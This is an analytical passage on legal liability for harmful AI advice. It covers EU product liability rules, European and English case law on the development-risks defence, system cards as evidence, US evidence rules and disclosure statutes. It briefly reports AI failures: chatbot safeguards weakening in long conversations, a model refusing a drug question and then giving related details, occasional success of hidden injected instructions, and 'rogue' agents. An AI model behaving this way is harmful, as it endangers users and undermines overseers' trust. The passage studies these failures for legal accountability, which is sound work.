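The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. This test resembles the rule Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. An AI that tells a householder to disable a gas safety device is arguably malfunctioning just as obviously, but a subtle misreading of his error log is not an obvious malfunction.

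Another presumption helps the man when proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity. He then has to show only that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes his case hard to prove. If his expert put the chance of a defect at only 60%, he would lose in a country whose courts normally demand near-certainty, but he might win with this presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the man had edited the conversation.

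### Software the developer still controls

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the product was probably not defective when it went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates. If an update in March removed the assistant's check on gas advice, the developer can't escape liability by proving that the assistant was safe in January.

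The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates. A manufacturer may still be liable for injuries caused by the lack of an update needed for safety, unless it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. Developers of online models can rarely use this exception because they install the updates themselves.

Continuing control also affects the development-risk defence. Under the 1985 directive, the court considers whether the defect could have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Article 11 of the new directive refers to that time "or" the period of the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, researchers publish a new class of failure in June, and the unchanged model injures someone in September. The developer might argue that "or" allows it to be judged by what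 was known in January. A recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time before the injury. That reading makes more sense, since the developer had three months to respond. If people had downloaded the model and the developer could no longer update their copies, January might still be the right date for judging what could have been discovered.

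Member states can exclude the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, so a developer sued in Helsinki over the heater accident could not use it. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products.

### Bottles, airbags and blood

The leading EU decision on the development risks defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint because no British judge had yet read the Act that way. It explained that the directive holds producers to the most advanced accessible knowledge in any field, regardless of industry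 practice or what the particular producer knew.

The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had illustrated that limit with a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Few AI developers could use this excuse, because researchers usually publish new model failures online in English. A rival company's confidential test results would be a better modern example.

The court left open what happens when a company knows that some of its products are dangerous but can't tell which. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided that question in *VI ZR 158/94* (1995). In 1990 a nine-year-old girl fetched two bottles of mineral water from her parents' cellar. One exploded, and glass splinters permanently damaged the sight in her left eye. The bottling company had inspected its reused bottles by eye several times, shone light through the base and mouth of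 each one, and tested them at a third more pressure than the water would exert. The lower courts thought that a hairline crack had caused the explosion and that no known method could catch every such crack, so they rejected her claim.

The Bundesgerichtshof reversed them. Everyone in the business had long known that cracked bottles could explode, and customers could expect sound ones even if nobody could find every crack. The defence covers only dangers that nobody could yet recognise. The company therefore had to pay for the girl's financial losses without proof of fault. Her claim for pain and suffering, which at that time depended on fault, went back to the lower court. Austria's supreme court (OGH) took a similar view of a cap that flew off a mineral-water bottle, holding in *4 Ob 87/97s* (1997) that the maker's ability to avoid or detect the flaw was irrelevant to strict liability.

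The German judges also reasoned that the defence applies to dangers in a product's design, not to faults that arise in production. An AI developer would rely on this distinction, because a model's weakness looks more like a design flaw than a production fault such as a cracked bottle.

A later German case concerns design and something very like a strange input. In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto an unpaved verge, and that the airbags injured an artery in his neck and led to a stroke. An expert found that blows to the car's underside had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The airbag system had worked as BMW designed it.

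*Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a decision of Germany's Bundesgerichtshof, concerns a BMW whose airbags misfired. BMW had recalled earlier models in Mexico and the United States in 1999 because their side airbags misfired, and had then changed the software again. The lower court accepted that BMW had not known of the problem in this model and thought BMW could trust that the danger was gone. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision and sent the case back. It held that the state of science and technology may be ahead of what an industry does. The expert had mentioned ultrasonic sensors that could check whether anything had touched the car, but a maker has to adopt a safer design only if it is ready for mass production and reasonable in cost. If a danger is unavoidable, the maker must consider whether to sell the product at all, and if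 it does, it may have to warn people.

The Bundesgerichtshof stated the rule for the defence most clearly in *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013), a case about an under-sink water heater. According to the passage reproduced by Burckhardt (2013), the defence applies only if the general risk that comes with the chosen design was undiscoverable. It is not enough that the specific fault that caused the injury was undiscoverable. The court cited both the bottle and airbag decisions for this, so the rule covers flaws in design as well as in production.

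In England, 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period it had no test that could identify an infected bag. Its lawyers argued that the development risks defence applied if nobody could discover the defect in the particular bag. Mr Justice Burton rejected this in the High Court in *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). He held that the defence protects a producer only until accessible knowledge reveals the problem, after which the producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk".

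Not every court has agreed. Burton discussed an Amsterdam court that had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no practical screening test could yet detect such a recent infection, and Australian judges who had accepted a similarly worded defence for oysters carrying hepatitis A. According to Hansard (2001), the British government chose not to appeal against his decision, although it said an appeal could have clarified the future liability of health bodies. Later English judges, in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), disagreed with Burton's view that a court deciding whether a product is defective must ignore whether the danger was avoidable, but they did not overturn his reading of the defence.

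### Whether a model resembles infected blood

A developer that releases a general-purpose model knows that some inputs will produce unsafe answers but can't list them. The blood service likewise knew that some of its bags were unsafe but couldn't tell which. It had a better excuse because it had to supply hospitals, whereas a developer can delay a release or keep its model off dangerous subjects. A developer can also insure against injuries it can't prevent, which the Advocate General in the 1997 case considered a proper response to foreseeable risks. If the developer weren't liable, whoever happened to send one of those inputs would bear the loss.

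The developer can reply that the blood service's knowledge was far more specific, because doctors knew that transfusions could transmit a particular kind of hepatitis even before anyone had identified the virus. Knowing that "some inputs are unsafe" is more like knowing that blood sometimes carries disease. A blood service that knew only this in 1975 could still have used the defence for HIV, which nobody had discovered. Everyone also knows that software has bugs. If that knowledge defeated the defence, no software company could use it, yet the European Parliament and Council kept the defence when they extended the law to software.

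That reply succeeds against the broadest description of the risk, but it doesn't help the developer in the heater case. The general risk in the airbag case was that the airbags would go off without a crash. For a developer, the equivalent risk is that its assistant will give dangerous advice about gas, and the man's message corresponds to the pothole. If the court wanted a narrower description, it could use the weakening of safety behaviour when users mix languages. Researchers had published related evidence in 2023, and a few hundred tests would have revealed the fault.

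The anomalous tokens of 2022 are harder to classify. If one of them had made a model recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, a claimant could argue that wrong doses were a known danger of such models. The developer should win, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and nobody knew enough to look for it. A German court might still rule for the claimant by treating wrong doses as the general risk of the design.

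The developer might do better to argue that its product was not defective. Burton accepted that a fully known and socially accepted risk may lower the safety people are entitled to expect, and the claimants' lawyers had given alcohol as an example. A developer could say the same about chatbots' mistakes, but a general warning about AI mistakes is much vaguer than what most drinkers roughly know about alcohol's effects on them. In the blood case, doctors knew of the risk but patients generally did not, so it did not lower the safety that patients were entitled to expect.

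### When every copy has the same flaw

Most bags of blood and bottles of mineral water were safe, and an infected bag differed from what the producer meant to supply. Every copy of the same version of a model has the same parameters, and therefore the same weaknesses. A million users may never notice a weakness that any of them could trigger. Burton thought that cases about standard products, whose flaws come from the design, would be more complex than the one before him.

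In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13, 2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if products in the same group or series have a potential defect, a court may treat any of them as defective without proof that the particular product is defective. A pacemaker manufacturer had found that a sealing component in some of its devices could slowly fail. Surgeons replaced the devices, and health insurers sued for the cost, though nobody had shown that the removed pacemakers were faulty. In *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), Germany's Bundesgerichtshof applied the ruling to the pacemakers because of their function, the patients' vulnerability and the exceptional harm a failure could cause.

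The European Parliament and Council included a similar rule in the recitals to the new directive, which allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital introduces the rule after discussing products such as life-sustaining medical devices, so the developer could object that a household assistant is nothing like a pacemaker. This objection has little force when the copies of the assistant are identical. The pacemaker patients needed a special rule because perhaps only a few devices in the series had a bad seal. If one claimant proves that a version of the assistant gives dangerous advice in mixed-language conversations, the next user of that version hardly needs such a rule, because their copy has the same defect.

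The next claimant must still show that the same flaw caused the injury. Proof about mixed-language questions would be of little help to a woman who received bad advice about her medicine in plain English. The appliance firm may also have changed its instructions between the two accidents, or the developer may have replaced the model without changing the product's name.

A shared flaw also weakens the comparison with blood, to developers' disadvantage. Knowing that one bag was infected did not make the next bag any safer, but a developer that finds one dangerous answer can search for similar ones and correct the model for everyone. It therefore has less reason to call the defect undetectable.

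### Injuries outside the directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence or other fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc reported that in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough.

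The AI Act sets safety requirements and provides for fines, but it does not give injured people a general right to compensation. Because the proposal was withdrawn, victims not covered by the product directive must rely on each country's ordinary law. These victims include companies, and people who have suffered only financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

Harm during testing is another gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release. A manufacturer has a defence under the directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer that used an unreleased model as its own online sales agent might not have this defence, because the directive also covers products that companies make and use commercially themselves. American product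 law does not go this far. An agent that escaped from a research test would be much harder to bring within the directive.

Great Britain no longer has to follow EU law and keeps the 1987 Act, including its gap for pure software, unless the Law Commission's review leads to a change. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If the developer releases the assistant across the UK after that date, a user injured in Belfast should be able to claim without proving fault, while a user with the same injury in Liverpool would probably have to prove negligence.

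## What developers record about known failures, and what the records prove

To win a negligence claim, the user in Liverpool would need evidence of what the developer knew, or could have found out, before the accident. The developer holds most of that evidence in its test results, complaint logs and staff messages. It may have published some of it in a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards that developers usually release with the model.

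### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" of a page or two with each model, listing its intended uses, unsuitable uses, and accuracy for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. A page or two is enough for a model that does one job, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages.

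Anthropic tested the model on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, none of them Portuguese. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time on its own, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer app. A business that builds on a model, like the appliance firm in the heater case, has to write its own instructions, so the lower figure would be more relevant to it.

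The company also tested longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steered the model towards something harmful. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of the time without the app's instructions and 94% with them. On single messages on the same subjects, it scored over 99% either way. Anthropic used different tests and grading rules for the two, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. The 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, which is about what 50 independent conversations would give if this is the usual 95% margin. The simulated users were trying to make the model fail, so the result does not mean that 40% of distressed people get a bad response.

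A jury might learn more from Anthropic's descriptions of how the model failed. In tests about illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. It once declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic noted that it had graded strictly and that many of these answers discouraged drug use, but also that it had seen the pattern in earlier models. After writing this about its own model, a developer could hardly claim surprise if a household assistant refused to tell someone how to override a gas cut-out and then explained how the cut-out worked.

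OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, attackers who adapt over several turns, and malicious instructions hidden in outside content. The model resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions, so about one in 480 succeeded. OpenAI built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average use.

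Ordinary mistakes take up little of the card. OpenAI gave about three pages to health and hallucinations, and about 50 to whether the model does what people intend and whether people can monitor its reasoning. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October update on two related models, adds a separate mental health benchmark. Both documents include a test of hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. A claimant could therefore ask OpenAI what other failures users had flagged, such as dangerous answers about gas.

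Developers seldom publish a pass mark for ordinary failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement against levels called "High" and "Critical", but has no equivalent level for bad household advice. Even the formal thresholds can be vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's November card leaves unclear what higher score on its biology tests would have triggered stricter treatment. If a company didn't choose a pass mark beforehand, a jury can't tell from a score of 60% whether the company thought that was good enough.

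Older model cards from Google and Meta show how much these records can vary. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Anyone injured before then could not have read the card, though Google's internal test results would still have been evidence. Meta warned in its 2023 card for Llama 2 that it had tested the model only in English, that no testing could cover every scenario, and that nobody could predict the model's outputs. The warning about English would help a claimant like the man in the heater case. The other two warnings apply to every language model and would not have helped an engineer decide what to fix.

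Cards also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic made the first corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days. Lawyers on both sides therefore need the version that was current on the day of the accident.

Other records fill some of the gaps. A usage policy shows which dangerous uses a company had in mind, and Anthropic's also sets extra requirements for high-risk uses. Several developers pay outsiders to report flaws, but mostly security flaws and ways around safeguards. When OpenAI launched its scheme in 2023, it excluded complaints about the content of the model's answers, which it directed to a separate form. The public AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm since 2020. It relies heavily on news stories, so it tends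 to miss failures that nobody publicised, and it rarely includes the full conversation.

### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

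The passage is strong evidence of actual knowledge. American courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but a company's own statement is admissible against it. Someone injured by ChatGPT in a long conversation in 2026 could show the jury this passage and would need little else to prove that OpenAI knew of the problem.

The Raines have more to prove, because their son died four months before the August statement. The words "We have learned over time" help them, because they suggest that OpenAI knew about the problem before August. The Raines can ask for the test results and messages from which the company learned of it, and the date of the earliest one could matter more than the statement. They would still have to prove that Adam's conversations went wrong in this way, and that OpenAI could reasonably have done something about it. OpenAI can use the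 same passage to argue that it was studying the problem and being open about it.

The passage also describes a class of failure that is narrow enough to test. An engineer could put the same suicidal message at the first, hundredth and thousandth turn of otherwise similar conversations and compare the replies. OpenAI described two more classes in the same post. Its automatic filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was. ChatGPT might also fail to recognise delusional thinking, as when a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly reinforce it. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother allege a similar failure, though OpenAI published the post three weeks after the two died.

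Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concerns catastrophic harm, lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". A claimant could not prove from this that Anthropic knew about any particular context. OpenAI's passage would not help the man in the heater case either, because his trouble came from a single message.

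The passage was a poor warning to users. Few people read a company's blog before opening its app, and someone in despair 400 messages into a conversation is unlikely to go looking for it. ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during very long sessions, but a suggestion to rest is not a warning that the replies may be getting less safe. System cards are even less likely to reach ordinary users. OpenAI publishes shorter versions, but one of them, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, opens with the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

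A useful warning would appear in the conversation itself, when it reaches about the length at which tests show the safeguards weakening. OpenAI could protect a suicidal user better by having a different model take over than a warning would.

A card works better as a warning to other businesses. It is reasonable to expect the appliance firm's engineers to read a report on the model they are using. Anthropic urges businesses that use its model to add their own safeguards where users may be in distress. If the heater assistant's developer had published similar advice about gas and the firm had ignored it, a jury might shift some of the blame to the firm. But the advice would have to mention the problem. If a card lists seven tested languages and Portuguese isn't among them, a careful reader can infer that nobody tested it, but it would be much more helpful to report that safety behaviour weakens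 when users mix languages.

### Using later fixes as evidence

OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times after the August statement. A week later, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. That October, according to The Decoder, it reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates for spotting danger that emerges gradually.

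The Raines would like to tell a jury that a company able to do all this within months could have done it sooner. American evidence law usually bars that argument. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. One reason is that companies might hesitate to fix a danger if the fix would count as an admission of fault. Another is that a later precaution is weak evidence of what seemed reasonable earlier. The English judge Baron Bramwell made a similar point in 1869, when he objected to the idea that the world must have been foolish before because it grows wiser as it grows older.

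The rule has exceptions that matter for software. A claimant may use a later fix to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that, or to contradict a witness. If an OpenAI engineer testified that no one could keep safeguards working through a long conversation, the court would probably admit the 95% figure. The rule also covers only measures taken after the claimant's own injury, so someone hurt in January 2026 could tell the jury about the parental controls introduced in autumn 2025. Developers fix online models constantly, so later claimants can often cite a fix that an earlier one couldn't.

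Most federal courts also allow evidence of a fix by someone other than the defendant. If the appliance firm added a filter for gas advice after the heater accident, the man could probably use that as evidence against the developer.

California's state courts apply a narrower rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when a vehicle plunged into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. The maker later switched to iron. California's supreme court let the jury hear about the change because the state's rule excludes such evidence in negligence claims, but not in strict product liability claims. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved just to avoid creating evidence for one case.

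That reasoning applies even more strongly to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The choice of court can also determine what the jury hears. The Raines are suing in California state court and allege strict liability as well as negligence, so they could use OpenAI's later changes to support the strict liability claim. Soelberg's estate is in federal court, where Rule 407 bars that use for both kinds of claim.

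In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a case about a logging machine that caught fire, a federal appeals court held that Rule 407 does not exclude a company's report on what went wrong. A developer's internal diagnosis of the heater accident could therefore reach the jury even if the repair could not, unless some other protection applied, such as the confidentiality of work done for its lawyers. Similarly, a judge might admit the diagnosis in OpenAI's August statement, which concerns long conversations, and exclude the promises to improve.

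England has no general rule against evidence of later fixes. A judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury, and can decide how much weight to give a fix. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

### What engineers and drug companies write down

Engineers have a more systematic way of recording what might go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in 1949, a team goes through a design part by part and lists how each part could fail, what would follow, why it might happen and what would catch it. In the traditional version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. An entry for the heater assistant might look like this:

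- **Failure:** the assistant leaves out its gas warning when a question mixes languages.
- **Effect:** the user disables a safety device and breathes carbon monoxide.
- **Likely cause:** safety training used mostly single-language messages.
- **Existing check:** a test set in English only.
- **Scores:** severity 10, likelihood 2, difficulty of detection 9, for a total of 180.
- **Action:** add 600 mixed-language tests before release, with a named engineer responsible.

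An assistant that often gives the wrong oven temperature might score 2 for severity, 7 for likelihood and 5 for detection, for a product of 70. The team would deal with the gas problem first, even though it is much rarer. Multiplying the scores is crude, since a severity of 10 is not exactly five times as bad as a 2. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a table of priorities in their joint handbook.

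The scores would matter less in court than the other entries, which would show what the developer feared, what it decided to do, who was responsible and whether that person did it. System cards rarely connect a failure to a cause, an action and a deadline. A developer could not list every possible failure of a general-purpose model, because the model has no fixed set of parts or uses, but it could keep such a log for the classes of failure it knows about, starting with those that could kill someone.

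US rules require a drug company to report a side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about it if it is both serious and unexpected. "Unexpected" means, roughly, that the drug's current label does not list it. Injuries from strange inputs to AI systems would often count as unexpected under a similar rule, because no system card would have mentioned them.

Doctors and patients report only some of a drug's side effects, and a report doesn't prove that the drug was responsible. The FDA can't calculate how common a side effect is from these reports alone, because it doesn't know exactly how many people took the drug. The developer of an online model can estimate much better how common a failure is, because it knows how many conversations took place and can search them for similar failures. But it usually doesn't learn what happened afterwards, such as whether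 a user went to hospital.

### Ordinary failures and the disclosure laws

Governments have begun to require records from the developers of the most powerful models, but mainly about disasters. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes, while the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code, among other rules.

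| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| Main records | A public safety framework, and a public report on each new model | Largely the same as California's | Model documentation, and a safety report to the EU's AI Office for the most capable models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
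| Would the heater accident count? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Probably |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Ten thousand separate gas poisonings would not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. The statute does require incident reports for some smaller harms, including a death or injury that results from losing control of a model, but an assistant giving bad advice when asked does not count as loss of control.

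The man might get more help from SB 53's requirement that a developer's public report on a new model list the languages the model supports and its intended uses. If the list included Portuguese and household advice, the developer would find it difficult to say it never expected his question.

The EU code covers more kinds of accident. When a signatory has good reason to think that one of its most capable models contributed to serious harm to someone's health, it must tell the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody died. The man's three weeks in hospital should count as serious harm. However, the only risks every signatory must assess before release are large-scale ones, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the developer could comply without testing advice about gas. It also wouldn't have to report cases where users received the same advice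 and ignored it. The reports go to the regulator, so the man would probably need a court order to see one.

Suicide is a partial exception to this focus on disasters. A separate California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be useful evidence of what a company knew, because it reflects how often the company's systems detected danger. It won't cover the cases those systems missed or what the chatbot said after a referral.

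### Whether it pays not to look

Since a developer's records can prove what it knew, its lawyers may prefer that it keep fewer. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits is likely to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This worries him because society depends heavily on the same companies to find those risks, and he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". Rane calls this a paradox, because the companies best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to try.

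The problem is easy to reproduce with invented figures. Suppose a fault will cause $10 million of injuries next year, a cheap test would reveal it, and a fix would cost $5 million. The developer has three choices:

1. It doesn't test. Claimants have a 20% chance of proving that it should have, so it expects to pay $2 million.
2. It tests, finds the fault and fixes it, which costs $5 million.
3. It tests, finds the fault and does nothing. Claimants then have its own test results and a 90% chance of winning, so it expects to pay $9 million, and perhaps punitive damages too.

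A developer that cared only about money would not test, although the fix would prevent twice as much harm as it costs.

Lawsuits give companies some reason to think this way. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states support their claims about "rogue" AI agents with the company's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. American courts also rarely let a company keep its safety reviews secret just because they are candid. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for routine reviews held before an accident, partly because companies have good reasons to hold them even without one.

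The same lawsuits show that staying silent about failures can also hurt a developer. The states' main accusation, as Bernard and Hendrix describe it, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A company that had published its failure rates prominently could answer that accusation better. Records also help a careful developer prove that it was careful, and business customers may refuse to buy a model without them. If the fix in the example cost $100,000 instead of $5 million, testing would be the cheapest choice by far. So the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest when a developer suspects that a fault will be expensive to fix, and Anthropic's publishing a score of 60% doesn't show what companies do in that situation.

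The law already addresses this through constructive knowledge, which includes what a reasonable test would have shown. In the example, this makes fixing the fault cheaper than ignoring it once claimants can expect to win more than half the time. They might win that often in the heater case, but they would struggle with an obscure fault, because they would have to show that someone should have looked for it without having the results of that search.

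Rane would change who has to prove what, through rebuttable presumptions like those in the new EU product liability directive. One is that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict. Another is that people should not use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming someone. A developer could rebut them by:

- publishing analyses that cover the full scope of the model's behaviour
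- having independent testers try it on a representative sample of its actual uses, "without sugar-coating or obfuscation"
- releasing data and code that let others verify the results
- reviewing a model again before anyone puts it to a different use.

If these presumptions raised the claimants' chance of winning from 20% to 80% whenever a developer had not tested, staying ignorant would cost $8 million in the example, and the developer would do better to test and pay for the fix. In the heater case, the rule on reviewing new uses would have required someone to check the general-purpose model again before it became a household assistant, and advice about gas is one of the first things a reviewer would try.

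The proposal would need adjusting before a court could use it. No developer could meet the first condition if it were read literally, because nobody can describe the full scope of a general-purpose model's behaviour. A court could instead ask for a reasonable account of the main uses and known classes of failure. Real conversations are the most representative test data, but a developer can't publish its users' medical questions so that others can check its results. The presumption against using AI where it could hurt people is also too broad, because it would cover medical advice and driving, where a good system may prevent more injuries than it causes. The presumption about unpredictability is easier to defend, since it mostly requires the developer to produce evidence it already has or could easily get.

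Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and calls for regulation before release. Government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts would have the power to make developers investigate and reduce their models' risks, so a developer could not avoid learning about a risk by declining to test. This is the most direct of the three answers, but it works only for the dangers the regulator asks about. If regulators concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, as SB 53 does, developers will have no more reason than before to test for bad advice about heaters.

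Under the FDA's rules, a company that reports a side effect is not admitting that its drug caused it. Legislators could require AI developers to report, on the same terms, ordinary failures that cause serious injuries or near misses. The man could then use an earlier report to show that the developer had heard of the problem, but he would still have to prove that its model gave him the bad advice and that the developer should have prevented it.
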